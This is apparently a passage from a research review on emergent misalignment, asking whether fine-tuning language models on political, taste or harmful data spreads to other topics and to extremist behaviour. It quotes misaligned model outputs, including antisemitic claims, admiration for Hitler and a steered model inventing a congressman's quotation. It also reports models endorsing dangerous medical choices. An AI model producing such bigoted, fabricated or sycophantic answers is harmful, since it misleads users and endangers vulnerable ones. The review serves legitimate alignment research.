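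*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether such a structure causes emergent misalignment. In the study, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, read the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the model's activity had to come from how the prompt described the speaker. Nadaf did this in four unrelated domains and found that the differences had a lot in common.

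Removing this shared pattern from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Removing a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. Adding the shared pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

These numbers come from one model, and Nadaf extracted the pattern after alignment training, so it could have arisen in either pretraining or alignment training. Marks and colleagues cite other evidence that chatbots reuse what they learned in pretraining, including that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the finished chatbot. They also acknowledge that this evidence is biased, because representations left over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, in which case researchers will keep finding them and missing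 the rest.

Partisan training might also weaken a model's default Assistant character without giving it a harmful one. Some helpful features weaken in misaligned models. The one that falls most is what OpenAI calls the "assistant persona", which is most active at the start of the chatbot's replies. Restoring it alone brought misalignment below 1 per cent in every misaligned model tested. OpenAI speculates that adopting any new persona, even a harmless one, involves suppressing the default one. But weakening features of this kind in the original model did little to make it misaligned, so losing them seems to remove a defence against misalignment more than it causes misalignment. A model that had lost some of this defence might be easier to corrupt later, and a test straight after the partisan training would not detect this.

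### Why a narrow lesson spreads

A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice could learn only to give bad medical advice, but it seems easier for the model to learn a broad change to a generally bad persona. Graham and colleagues credit Soligo and colleagues (2026) with showing this, and several other results support it.

A model can infer a harmful character from very little information. Fine-tuning on written answers shows it thousands of words of bad advice, any of which might hint at a bad character, while reinforcement learning gives it only a score for each answer it produces. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers, and it still became broadly misaligned. They took this to mean that general misalignment is "easy to specify" and may already exist in the model as a representation.

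In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to look for a narrow solution, a run that learned the task equally well but stayed better behaved elsewhere. They didn't find a strong one. They also found that the model's activity on a test question before narrow training helped predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. So the effects of fine-tuning depend partly on what was already in the model.

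In Nadaf's experiment, removing the persona pattern prevented broad misalignment but also stopped the model from learning the bad advice. This fits the idea that the model learned the narrow behaviour through the character, but the experiment didn't produce a model that was bad in one domain and good everywhere else. A clearer result is that broad misalignment increased when Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four domains. Bad advice on four subjects is stronger evidence about a person's character than bad advice on one, which may only show that they don't know the subject.

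Partisan data may work in the same way. "Answer as a conservative economist would" could be easier to learn than "favour consumption taxes and change nothing else", and the shifts on criminal justice after economics training are consistent with this. But the experiments on ease of learning all used harmful data, where the easy general solution was a harmful character. With partisan data, the easy solution might be the character of an ordinary partisan, which would produce ideological generalisation without bundling.

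### Where partisanship sits

Models represent political sides in a form that is fairly easy to detect. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three open models for statements by each of 552 American politicians, giving little more than the name. They then trained linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, to predict how liberal or conservative each politician's voting record was. The best probe in each model had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with the real scores of politicians it wasn't trained on, compared with about 0.15 for probes trained on shuffled scores.

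The same probes, without retraining, also predicted the slant of 400 news outlets, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.80. This suggests that the models had not simply memorised the scores of famous politicians. Adding the probe's direction to the activations pushed essays on subjects such as abortion and gun control to the left or right. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar steering in several languages.

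Research suggests that models represent political ideology in several partly separate structures. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025), directions found using politicians' scores worked well for detecting political bias but less well for simulating votes. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the neurons of left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models. About 4 per cent of neurons differed between the versions on all six topics tested, which included crime and science, and under 1 per cent mattered for only one topic. Copying the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original model moved its answers to the right on every topic, while copying the activity of the topic-specific neurons mostly affected answers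 on that topic. General neurons are one way that training on a single issue could affect others, and that penalizing one opinion could affect the opinions that usually go with it.

Two papers examine what alignment training does to this structure in Llama 3.1 8B. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) trained probes on the aligned model's activations as it processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Given one random tweet from each party, a single direction at layer 18 of 32 could distinguish which tweet came from which party about 94 per cent of the time.

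Tam's *The Neutral Mask* then used that direction to compare the model before and after alignment training, on 84 prompts. Scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253 in the base model and from about −0.01 to 0.39 in the aligned model. Tam also picked out five features with recognisable political content, such as progressive advocacy or attacks on Joe Biden. All five were occasionally active in the base model but were at zero on every prompt in the aligned model.

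Tam concludes that alignment training cut the connection between the partisan structure and what the model writes, but the steering results suggest that training only weakened it. Strengthening the anti-Biden feature made the base model call federal diversity programmes "a joke" but left the aligned model describing their purpose. Pushing the aligned model along the full partisan direction, however, did change its text. It said that Medicare for All would be "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed to the right, and praised the policy as more equitable when pushed to the left.

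Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all, because the direction comes from the aligned model. On a typical prompt, only 18 of the 64 active features were the same in both models. The range certainly shrank along that direction, but whether it shrank as much along the base model's own partisan direction is unknown without a probe trained on the base model.

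When steering shifted the model's politics, the model also invented evidence, including a quotation from a Republican congressman about the tax cost of Medicare for All. This misconduct could suggest bundling, but the model was more likely imitating political journalism, which is full of quotations and bylines, than linking one side with dishonesty. Tam found fabrications after pushes in both directions, and one even after removing the partisan component.

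### The missing measurement

Researchers have found partisan directions and harmful ones, but no published study appears to report how far the two overlap, either before or after alignment training. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

overlap = (*p* · *h*) / (|*p*| |*h*|)

Here *p* is the political direction and *h* is the harmful one. The result is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite ways.

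Much of the work is already done. Anthropic extracted its evil vector from two open models, including the aligned Llama 3.1 8B that Tam studied. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.81 between the directions for harmful behaviour in a model fine-tuned on legal data and another fine-tuned on security data, which gives a rough idea of what cosine counts as close.

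A careful version would need more than one measurement, however. Tam's direction runs from Democratic to Republican, so if the Republican end overlapped with harm by 0.2, the Democratic end would automatically overlap by −0.2. This single direction would therefore miss a model that treated all strong partisans as suspect. It would be better to find a separate direction for each side, measured against neutral answers, and to do the same separately in the base model. An overlap in the base model came from the pretraining text, while one that appeared only afterwards probably came from alignment training.

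A small overlap can also be far above chance and still mean very little. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so even 0.1 would be far above chance. Nadaf's study used a different scale, where 1 means that two patterns coincide. The reckless-speaker pattern overlapped with a pattern for writing style by 0.182, over a hundred times the random level. Nadaf still counted the two as mostly distinct, because the reckless-speaker patterns from different domains overlapped with each other by 0.513. A political study could make the same comparison, and could also hold the words fixed while changing the description of the speaker, as Nadaf did.

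### Explanations that don't need a harmful character

Even if training on a political view did make a model more harmful, inference about character might not be the reason.

The model might have learned only that it was breaking a rule. If alignment training penalises an opinion, giving that opinion is a violation, and a character that breaks one rule may break others. The content of the opinion wouldn't matter, so a penalty on liking pineapple on pizza would have the same effect, and so might expressing any unpopular view. This would still be bundling, but the remedy would be to stop penalising the view, and more text about pleasant conservatives or socialists wouldn't help much. Rule-breaking can't explain everything, though. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to prefer country music, which breaks no rule, its score for extreme content on hard-right prompts rose from 0.09 to 0.65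 on a scale from 0 to 1. An inference about what kind of person likes country music explains this result much better.

A model might also infer a harmful character from writing style. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a glossy wellness magazine without changing their content. After GPT-4.1 was trained on these, its score for pushing back against users with dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Style can also be confused with politics inside a model. Tam investigated why the aligned Llama's neutral answers landed on the Republican side and found that the feature that contributed most tracked formal writing with numbered points and cited sources, which Republicans in the tweet collection happened to use more. Answer length can be misleading too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to fix misaligned models almost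 at once, but much of this apparent improvement disappeared when the good and bad examples had similar lengths. If right-leaning training answers are blunter than left-leaning ones, a difference in harm after training could come from the bluntness.

Fine-tuning may also just weaken safety training. Many studies have found that fine-tuning on almost any data makes models somewhat less safe, and one of Graham and colleagues' results looks like an example of this. A judge model scored answers to two sets of 85 prompts for extreme content.

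| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| After right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| After left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

A model that had taken on a right-wing character should not become more extreme on hard-left prompts, unless the judge was also counting right-wing extremity in those answers. A general loss of restraint would make the model more extreme on both hard-left and hard-right prompts. There is good evidence that forgetting safety training does not fully explain the change, at least in emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

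Harmful training may also damage the model's ability to play characters at all. Costa and Vicente had models answer questionnaires in a range of roles. After harmful fine-tuning, the models' answers became more all-or-nothing, and their answers to the same question in the same role became less stable. Such a model might express any political view crudely, and a grader could mistake that crudeness for a change in its politics.

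Interference is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A model has more features than it can store separately, so some of them share space, and strengthening one can strengthen others that share its space. According to work that Graham and colleagues cite, correlations in the training data determine which features interfere. If an opinion and abuse often appear together in that data, training on the opinion could make the model somewhat more abusive without the model inferring anything about the speaker. The overlap measurement wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict an overlap.

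A more informative test would keep the words the same and change what they imply about the speaker, as was done with the insecure code by having users ask for it. Nadaf found that the first step of training pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more when the code had no innocent purpose. After 375 steps, though, the models trained on code with an innocent purpose gave misaligned answers at least as often as the others, so the effect may not be reliable in a model of this size. A political version of the test would train one model on partisan answers that nobody had asked for, and another on the same answers to users who had asked for that side of the argument. If only the first became more harmful, inference about character would be the better explanation.

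## Does training on a political stance spread to other topics and to harmful behaviour?

Training a model to take one side on a single political topic usually moves its answers on other topics to the same side. Researchers have found this in several models since 2024. It is much less clear whether such training also makes a model harmful, because most experiments measured only political opinions, and the few that measured anything else gave mixed results.

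### From one topic to another

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics, from crime to science, and a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each question. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 answers about one topic, all left-leaning or all right-leaning, after removing questions that touched on the other five. Both models generally moved to that side on the other topics. Training on right-leaning answers about race, for example, made GPT-3.5 lean strongly right on science.

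Training Llama 2 on just 100 left-leaning answers about gender moved its answers on economics almost to the left end of the scale. But training it on 100 right-leaning answers about gender made almost no difference on immigration, where the model started out fairly neutral.

GPT-4 judged the answers and might have been recognising only stock partisan phrases. Chen and colleagues therefore also gave the models the Political Compass, a questionnaire with its own scoring, and the results moved in the expected directions. A bigger limitation is that the main test told the models to answer from "a distinct political ideology", whether left, right or neutral. The test therefore shows which ideology a model picks when told to pick one, and training might change that choice without leading the model to volunteer political opinions to ordinary users.

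Zhang and colleagues, who used the same dataset to find the general political neurons, also tested whether those neurons cause the spread. They froze the neurons while training Llama 3.1 8B on right-leaning answers about one topic, then measured how far the model shifted on the other topics. Averaged over the six training topics, the shift was 0.42 with the general neurons frozen, compared with 0.63 with no neurons frozen and 0.69 with randomly chosen neurons frozen. Freezing the general neurons halved the spread from training on crime but barely reduced the spread from training on science. These neurons therefore account for some of the spread, but on average about two thirds of it remained when they were frozen.

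### What 200 economics answers changed

The economics experiment by Graham and colleagues is a harder test of whether a stance spreads, because the training answers stay within one academic subject and avoid partisan language. For each of the 200 questions, Claude Opus 4 wrote a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in a single response. The three datasets therefore have the same questions and dry tone, and differ mainly in stance.

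A GPT-4.1 judge scored each fine-tuned model's answers on other topics from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For a prompt *p* and a category of questions *k*, the shift is

Δₖ(*p*) = s̄ₖ(*p*, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(*p*, original model)

where s̄ is the average score over repeated answers. If the original model averages 0.60 on a prompt and the fine-tuned model averages 0.45, the shift is −0.15, which is a move to the right. The table gives average shifts for some of the categories.

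| Category | Right-leaning training | Balanced training | Left-leaning training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | −0.11 | +0.20 |
| Environment | −0.25 | −0.10 | +0.17 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | −0.05 | +0.23 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.20 |
| Consumer preferences | −0.18 | −0.01 | +0.16 |
| Food and drink | −0.11 | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| Neutral control questions | −0.02 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

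Scores on the control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, moved much less than scores on the other questions, so the training didn't simply push every score in one direction.

GPT-4.1 was judging versions of itself, but judge models from three other families or generations produced almost the same pattern, with correlations of at least 0.98. The effect also appeared without a judge, when the models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option on 159 questions. The original model chose the left-leaning option 70 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent after right-leaning training and 86 per cent after left-leaning.

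Those figures average over both orders of the options. An earlier version of the test always listed the right-leaning option first, which exaggerated the move to the right by about eleven percentage points. After right-leaning training, the model's usual choice on 40 per cent of the questions depended on which option came first, so many of its new opinions were evidently not very firm.

Some of the spread may come from word association rather than political opinion. Graham and colleagues asked models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. The original model chose options like "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 47 per cent of the time. Models trained on right-leaning economics chose them 54 or 55 per cent of the time, and models trained on left-leaning economics 39 to 42 per cent. A conservative character would have no obvious reason to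 prefer turning right, so a loose association with the word "right" seems a better explanation.

Training on workplace data had nearly as much effect as training on academic economics. The 62 practical answers about business and finance moved GPT-4.1 about three quarters as far as the academic economics did, in either direction. The 50 human-resources answers moved it 90 per cent as far as the left-leaning economics. One of these answers advises a company not to require everyone to return to the office, on the grounds that such rules are hardest on carers and disabled employees.

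Claude wrote all these datasets, so the team also tried questions and answers written by people, taken from the websites of right-leaning think tanks, such as the Heritage Foundation, and left-leaning ones, such as the Economic Policy Institute. The average shifts were smaller (−0.07 and +0.11) but in the expected directions. This is a weaker test of spread because the left-leaning pages already covered gun policy and immigration.

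### Balanced answers also moved the model to the right

After training on the balanced economics answers, GPT-4.1 moved slightly to the right, which brought it closer to the centre. Its average score over ten political and cultural categories fell by 0.05, from 0.58 to about 0.53, and the judge's instructions define 0.5 as neutral. Graham and colleagues take the shift to mean that balanced economics still has right-wing implications compared with the original model. But the balanced answers may instead have taught the model to be more even-handed.

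Some of the shift after right-leaning training might have come from training on any economics textbook, whatever its political slant. On the Political Compass, where negative numbers are left-wing, the original model scored −8.4 on economic questions. It scored −4.0 after right-leaning training and moved slightly further right, to −3.5, after balanced training. But on survey questions from the Pew Research Center, the balanced data moved the model only a third as far toward Republicans as the right-leaning data did.

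The same problem affects the replication on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Its average shifts were −0.04 after right-leaning training, −0.06 after balanced training and +0.09 after left-leaning training, so this measure gives no sign that the right-leaning stance itself moved Gemma to the right. The forced choices do show an effect, since Gemma's left-leaning choices fell by 18 points after right-leaning training but only 7 after balanced training. Tests for spread need a balanced version of the data for comparison, because comparing only with the original model would be misleading.

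### Prompting is a poor guide to what training will do

Fine-tuning might only bring out associations that a few examples in the prompt would also bring out. To test this, Graham and colleagues put five training examples in the prompt of the original GPT-4.1 and told it to keep the same style and values on every topic. On new economics questions, this shifted the model's answers almost as much as fine-tuning did. Five right-leaning examples produced a shift of −0.21, compared with −0.26 for fine-tuning.

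On criminal justice, the right-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model to the left by 0.11, while fine-tuning on the same data moved it to the right by 0.31. Left-leaning examples moved it to the left by 0.19, about the same as fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues recommend this kind of prompting as a low-compute preview of which direction training will move a model, but it would have predicted the wrong direction for right-leaning training on criminal justice, the topic that moved most.

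One possible reason is that examples of someone stating opinions encourage the model to state the opinions it already has. Examples from a snobbish lover of classical music also moved its answers on criminal justice to the left, by 0.19. Fine-tuning seems instead to change which opinions the model has. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, likewise fine-tuned three smaller models to take one of five ideological positions and found that naming the ideology in the prompt added little. However, they trained on many political topics at once, so their results are weak evidence on whether training on one topic spreads to others.

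### When the cue is a taste or a style

If a model infers a whole character from its training data, any cue associated with one side could shift its politics, even a cue with no political content. After training on 100 short answers that favoured country music over hip-hop, GPT-4.1 moved 0.30 to the right on criminal justice, about as far as it did after training on right-leaning economics. On a German questionnaire that matches voters to parties, its answers were closest to the Greens before the music training and closest to the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament, afterwards.

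Training on sports preferences did not have a similar effect. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and another to name teams from coastal states. The two models gave similar answers to most of the nine political questions, although the Southern model was predicted to become more conservative and the coastal model more liberal. Both supported gun rights more than the original model did, but they also supported abortion.

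Both models sometimes gave extreme answers, such as rating their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9, where the original model was almost certain to answer 9. When Terry asked the Southern model to explain its rating of 1, one of its replies was that the rating should have been 9. Terry suggests that the models may have become less coherent, or may have learned to express opinions, which the original model usually denies having.

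The results may differ because of the data. Terry's examples all pair the same question with the name of a team. The music data covers 100 different questions, and the answers often include reasons, such as wanting songs for children without filthy lyrics. That gives much more information about a person. But Terry also used a different model and different training settings, and tested with only nine questions, so the comparison doesn't show why one cue worked and the other didn't.

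Training on a particular writing style can also shift a model's political answers. In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the Victorian naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. Almost all the rewritten excerpts were rated politically neutral, and more of the rest leaned left than right. After training on them, GPT-4.1 still gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the Political Compass. The effect was weaker but persisted when half the excerpts kept Wallace's own wording.

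Critics of this experiment offered two other explanations. The style may have led the model to imitate Trump, whose opinions it had already learned, in which case the result may not apply to ordinary conservatives. Training on text in the style of many different conservatives would test this. Alternatively, GPT-4o-mini could have passed on some trait of its own through patterns in the text, an effect researchers call subliminal learning. To check for that, the experiment could be repeated with one model writing the text and a model from an unrelated family training on it.

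A persona can also mix left-leaning and right-leaning views. After training on the snobbish answers about classical music, GPT-4.1 gave right-leaning answers about transgender people but moved slightly to the left on the environment, as a real music professor might. In a poster about their study, Graham and colleagues say the models seem to adopt specific personas that depend on the details of the data, though the mechanism is still unknown.

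### From a stance to extremism

The spread of a political stance to other topics is not in itself misalignment. The extreme-views tests come closer to measuring harm because they check for antisemitism, excuses for mass killing and similar views. Training on right-leaning economics raised GPT-4.1's scores on both the hard-right and the hard-left prompts, which suggests that it made the model somewhat less restrained in general.

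The judge rated how strongly each answer resisted the extreme view, and Graham and colleagues reversed that rating to get the extremity score. An answer that deflects the question, or refuses without saying why, scores about 0.5. A model could therefore get a higher extremity score just because its answers had become drier and no longer explained what was wrong with a racist premise.

The team ran the hard-right test twice, with three answers per prompt the first time and five the second. The table shows both sets of results on the same scale, where higher scores are more extreme.

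| Training data | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Country music | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.28 | 0.29 |

In the first run, training on balanced economics raised the score exactly as much as training on right-leaning economics. In the second run, the right-leaning model scored 0.11 higher than the balanced one, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Most of the other scores hardly changed between runs, and the study doesn't explain why this one did. The evidence that right-leaning economics itself has an effect therefore depends heavily on the second run.

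The music results are more convincing. Training on a preference for pop and hip-hop roughly doubled or tripled the hard-right score, which again looks like general loosening, perhaps from learning to give short, blunt opinions. Training on a preference for country music raised the score far more in both runs. When asked about Jewish people, the country-music model wrote that they make up 40 per cent of Congress and have the power that people accuse them of having. This is bigotry, and the training data contained nothing like it.

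There is an effect on the left as well. On the hard-left prompts, which the team ran only once, the model scored 0.22 after training on balanced economics and 0.37 after training on left-leaning economics. The model trained on pop and hip-hop scored 0.40, and said landlords who live off inherited property are mostly parasites. The sizes of the left and right effects are hard to compare, because the two sets of prompts have different scoring instructions. For example, the hard-left instructions list "forced redistribution" among authoritarian measures, a term that someone who dislikes taxes could apply to any tax-funded welfare state.

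Averages also hide how often a model gives extreme answers. In the think-tank experiment, the share of answers scoring at least 0.7 rose from 0.4 per cent in the original model to 24.7 per cent after training on the right-leaning pages and 5.1 per cent after training on the left-leaning ones. The two collections differ in size and subject, and neither had a balanced version, so the gap may be partly due to what the pages were about.

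### Harm outside politics

Graham and colleagues also measured a kind of harm that, unlike bigotry, is not close to politics, although they don't present it as a test of bundling. They gave the models 40 prompts in which a user describes a dangerous delusion or plan, such as skipping chemotherapy or tapering off insulin. The score is 1 if the model fully pushes back and 0 if it fully agrees. The original GPT-4.1 scored 0.74.

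| Training answers | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic economics | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| The same, in a chatty tone | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Practical business and finance | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

The first two rows are evidence against bundling. Models trained on either side of academic economics pushed back at least as well as the original model, even though the right-leaning one had shifted a lot on criminal justice and the environment. A model's politics can evidently change a lot without making it worse at pushing back.

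The third row is the most suggestive result in the study. The three business datasets contain answers to the same 62 questions, and the right-leaning model pushed back much less than the other two. The comparison has most of the controls needed to test for bundling, but each score comes from a single training run and 40 prompts, with no confidence interval. It would be unwise to rely on this result until someone repeats the training several times.

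If the difference is real, it might come from respect for individual choice rather than a hostile character. The right-leaning answers favour individual choice, and a model that carried this over to medicine might defer to a patient who had decided to stop treatment. That would still be bundling, but it would need a different remedy, because the model would have to learn when not to defer to a person's choice.

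Alternatively, right-leaning data may do more damage because it conflicts with the model's existing lean. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that training a model against its own beliefs can make it misaligned. If political leanings count as beliefs, data should do more harm when it opposes the model's lean, whether that lean is left or right. This would explain the business result but not the academic one. The right-leaning academic answers conflicted with GPT-4.1's lean just as much, yet the model pushed back more than before.

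Training on non-political text can also do this much harm. Training on marketing copy for food supplements, in which every claim was backed by research, lowered the pushback score to 0.59.

### Harmless opinions and good advice

The clearest evidence that training on harmless opinions can cause misalignment comes from experiments on taste. Models that had become misaligned through training on medical disinformation or lies preferred unpopular music, buildings and atmospheres. In a follow-up experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for accordion polka remixes. It then gave misaligned answers to 15.9 per cent of the standard questions from research on emergent misalignment. Training on popular tastes, expressed just as forcefully, had a notably smaller effect. The results were similar on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

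The model might have learned to say unpopular things, many of which happen to be harmful, rather than to cause harm. One proposed test is to ask it about popular advice that may be bad for people, such as always following your passion when choosing a career. A contrarian model would reject the advice, while a malicious one would recommend it.

Either explanation would matter for politics. If a model picks up on unpopularity, the views most at risk of being treated as signs of misalignment would be those that are rare or unwelcome in its training, such as abolishing private landlords or ending all immigration. Mainstream positions on either side would be fairly safe. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an experiment could compare popular and unpopular views from both the left and the right.

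Training on good advice can also cause harm. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models on 1,000 answers about subjects such as animal breeding, where it is normal to select by sex. They then asked the models about fairness between men and women at work. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29.2–51.1 per cent. Training on advice to share research data similarly raised the rate on questions about users' privacy, to as much as 31.2 per cent.

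The models seem to have applied a rule learned from questions about animal breeding to questions about workplaces, where it didn't belong. The original models already represented both sets of questions similarly, and fine-tuning changed those representations in similar ways. Similar wording made the effect stronger, but it persisted when the researchers reworded the test questions. On other subjects, the models mostly behaved as before. The models trained on animal breeding gave misaligned answers to the standard questions about emergent misalignment less than 2 per cent of the time.

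Some of the worst political results could have the same cause. When asked what it thought about Black people, the model trained on right-leaning economics responded that remaining disparities mostly reflect differences in skills and preferences. That is one side of a real dispute about wages, but it is demeaning as an answer to a question about a whole race. A model could give this answer by reusing an argument from economics, without taking on a racist character. Bakman and colleagues did not train on any political stance, so this explanation is only an inference from their results.

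### Grok in July 2025

People often cite Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 as a real case of a political change leading to worse behaviour. Graham and colleagues list it among recent failures that show that control over alignment is still fragile. When a user on X asked which twentieth-century figure would best deal with someone who had supposedly celebrated the deaths of children in the Texas floods, Grok named Hitler. It also made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames.

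A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's published instructions telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. In its public apology, the company blamed a separate change, live for 16 hours, that told the bot to speak bluntly without worrying about offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. xAI said the underlying model had not changed.

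If that account is right, the episode shows how instructions can affect a finished model, not how training on a stance does. The instruction to match the tone of a post could explain much of Grok's behaviour, since many of the posts came from extremists. Grok may also have associated being politically incorrect with admiring Hitler, and the instructions may have drawn out that association. Checking this would require running the same model with each instruction separately, and with an instruction to offend conservatives instead. xAI said it had tested individual lines to find the ones responsible, but outsiders can't tell from its statement how much each contributed. The company also had an interest in blaming a few lines of text rather than its model.

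### The missing test

No published study appears to have asked politically trained models the standard questions about emergent misalignment. Graham and colleagues used the eight headline questions, but only on models given insecure code. Chen and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Terry measured only political answers. So nobody knows whether training a model on free-market or progressive economics would make it more likely to suggest that AIs should rule over humans, or to help a bored user do something dangerous.

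Filling this gap would take few resources. Graham and colleagues have released their training data, and training the six models on academic or chatty economics took only about 1.1 million tokens (fragments of text) in total. A researcher could train several copies of a model on each set of answers and ask them all the standard questions except the one about gender roles. If only one side's models scored worse, that would be direct evidence of bundling.

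The standard questions wouldn't be enough by themselves, because the models trained on animal breeding passed them while giving sexist advice about work. The broader benchmark from Domingues and colleagues would help, since it separates different kinds of misbehaviour. But its results would need careful interpretation, because one of its tests measures whether a model tailors its answers to a user's stated political affiliation. A model trained to favour one side might give fewer answers that suit the other side's supporters, and so appear to flatter users less, even though only its politics had changed.

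## Do models trained on harmful data take on political views?

Models fine-tuned on insecure code or bad advice can give political answers, but most of the published examples are extremist and have little to do with contested positions. No published study appears to have given such a model a standard political questionnaire, so it is unclear whether harmful training shifts a model's views on issues like taxes or immigration, or in which direction.

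### The political content of misaligned answers

Much of the output from models trained on harmful data is bad advice with no politics in it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues) quotes a model that told doctors to perform unnecessary surgery for extra money. Its other examples are claims that AIs are superior because they are so rational and that "men are warriors and leaders" whom women must support. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that models trained on insecure code often named Hitler or Stalin when asked about inspiring historical figures. These answers suggest admiration for tyrants more than a preference for the right or the left.

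The sexism comes closest to a contested position, since many people favour traditional roles for men and women.

Ordinary political opinions are rare among the published examples, which may be partly because researchers tend to publish the most shocking answers. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* includes one exception. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model retrained on insecure code answered that it would make kindness mandatory, set up a network of "empathy centers" and invest heavily in mental health research. If the answer has a political leaning, it is to the left. But the retraining may only have made the model more willing to state opinions. One of the original researchers replied that the model should be compared with models trained on secure code, and any conclusion about its political views would need the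 same control.

Models also seem to give fewer misaligned answers to questions about worldview than to questions about safety. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, gave misaligned answers more than 40 per cent of the time after training on wrong advice. The rate was generally highest on questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data, and lower on questions about persona and worldview.

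The best data on extremism come from a model that Graham and colleagues trained on false, pseudoscientific advice about food safety. The table shows its scores on the two sets of extreme-views prompts, alongside those of some of their other models.

| Training data | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Accurate food-safety advice | 0.15 | 0.15 |
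| False food-safety advice | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Country music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

Training on country music or left-leaning economics raised one score much more than the other, while the false advice raised both by about the same amount. The model defended the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, and suggested that only a few dozen people may have died at Tiananmen Square. Graham and colleagues observe that it accepts claims presented as challenges to the mainstream, whether from the left or the right.

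This is evidence against the idea that harmful training always pushes a model toward one political side. The evidence is limited because many of the prompts encourage agreement with an extreme claim, and this model agreed with almost anything. Its score for pushing back against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.10. Its score on school mathematics also fell by 16 percentage points, so some of the change may come from general damage to the model. The prompts also measure extremism, so they can't show the model's views on ordinary policy questions such as the right level of income tax.

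### What a political questionnaire would have to rule out

The closest thing to a political questionnaire is the moral foundations questionnaire that Costa and Vicente used, which covers concerns that liberals and conservatives tend to weigh differently. Each model answered 30 questions ten times in the role of each of 100 different people. The original GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating 19 per cent of the time. That rose to 48 per cent after training on secure code and 73 per cent after training on insecure code. These figures measure how extreme the answers were but not whether they were more liberal or conservative, and the model was always answering as someone else.

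The answers also became less stable. For 109 of the 3,000 combinations of person and question, the insecure-code model's ratings differed by at least four points on a scale from 0 to 5. This happened for only two combinations after training on secure code.

Instability could produce a false political result. Suppose a model chooses the left-leaning option on 70 per cent of questions. Harmful training then makes it answer a fraction *q* of the questions at random and leaves its other answers alone. Its new percentage of left-leaning choices is

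70 × (1 − *q*) + 50 × *q* = 70 − 20*q*

If half the answers are random, the figure falls from 70 to 60 per cent. The model then appears to have moved ten points to the right without adopting any right-wing opinions. A model that started on the right would seem to move left for the same reason. Randomness alone can't move the figure past 50 per cent, so a result beyond that point would be much more convincing evidence of a change in views, especially if the model gave the same answers when asked again.

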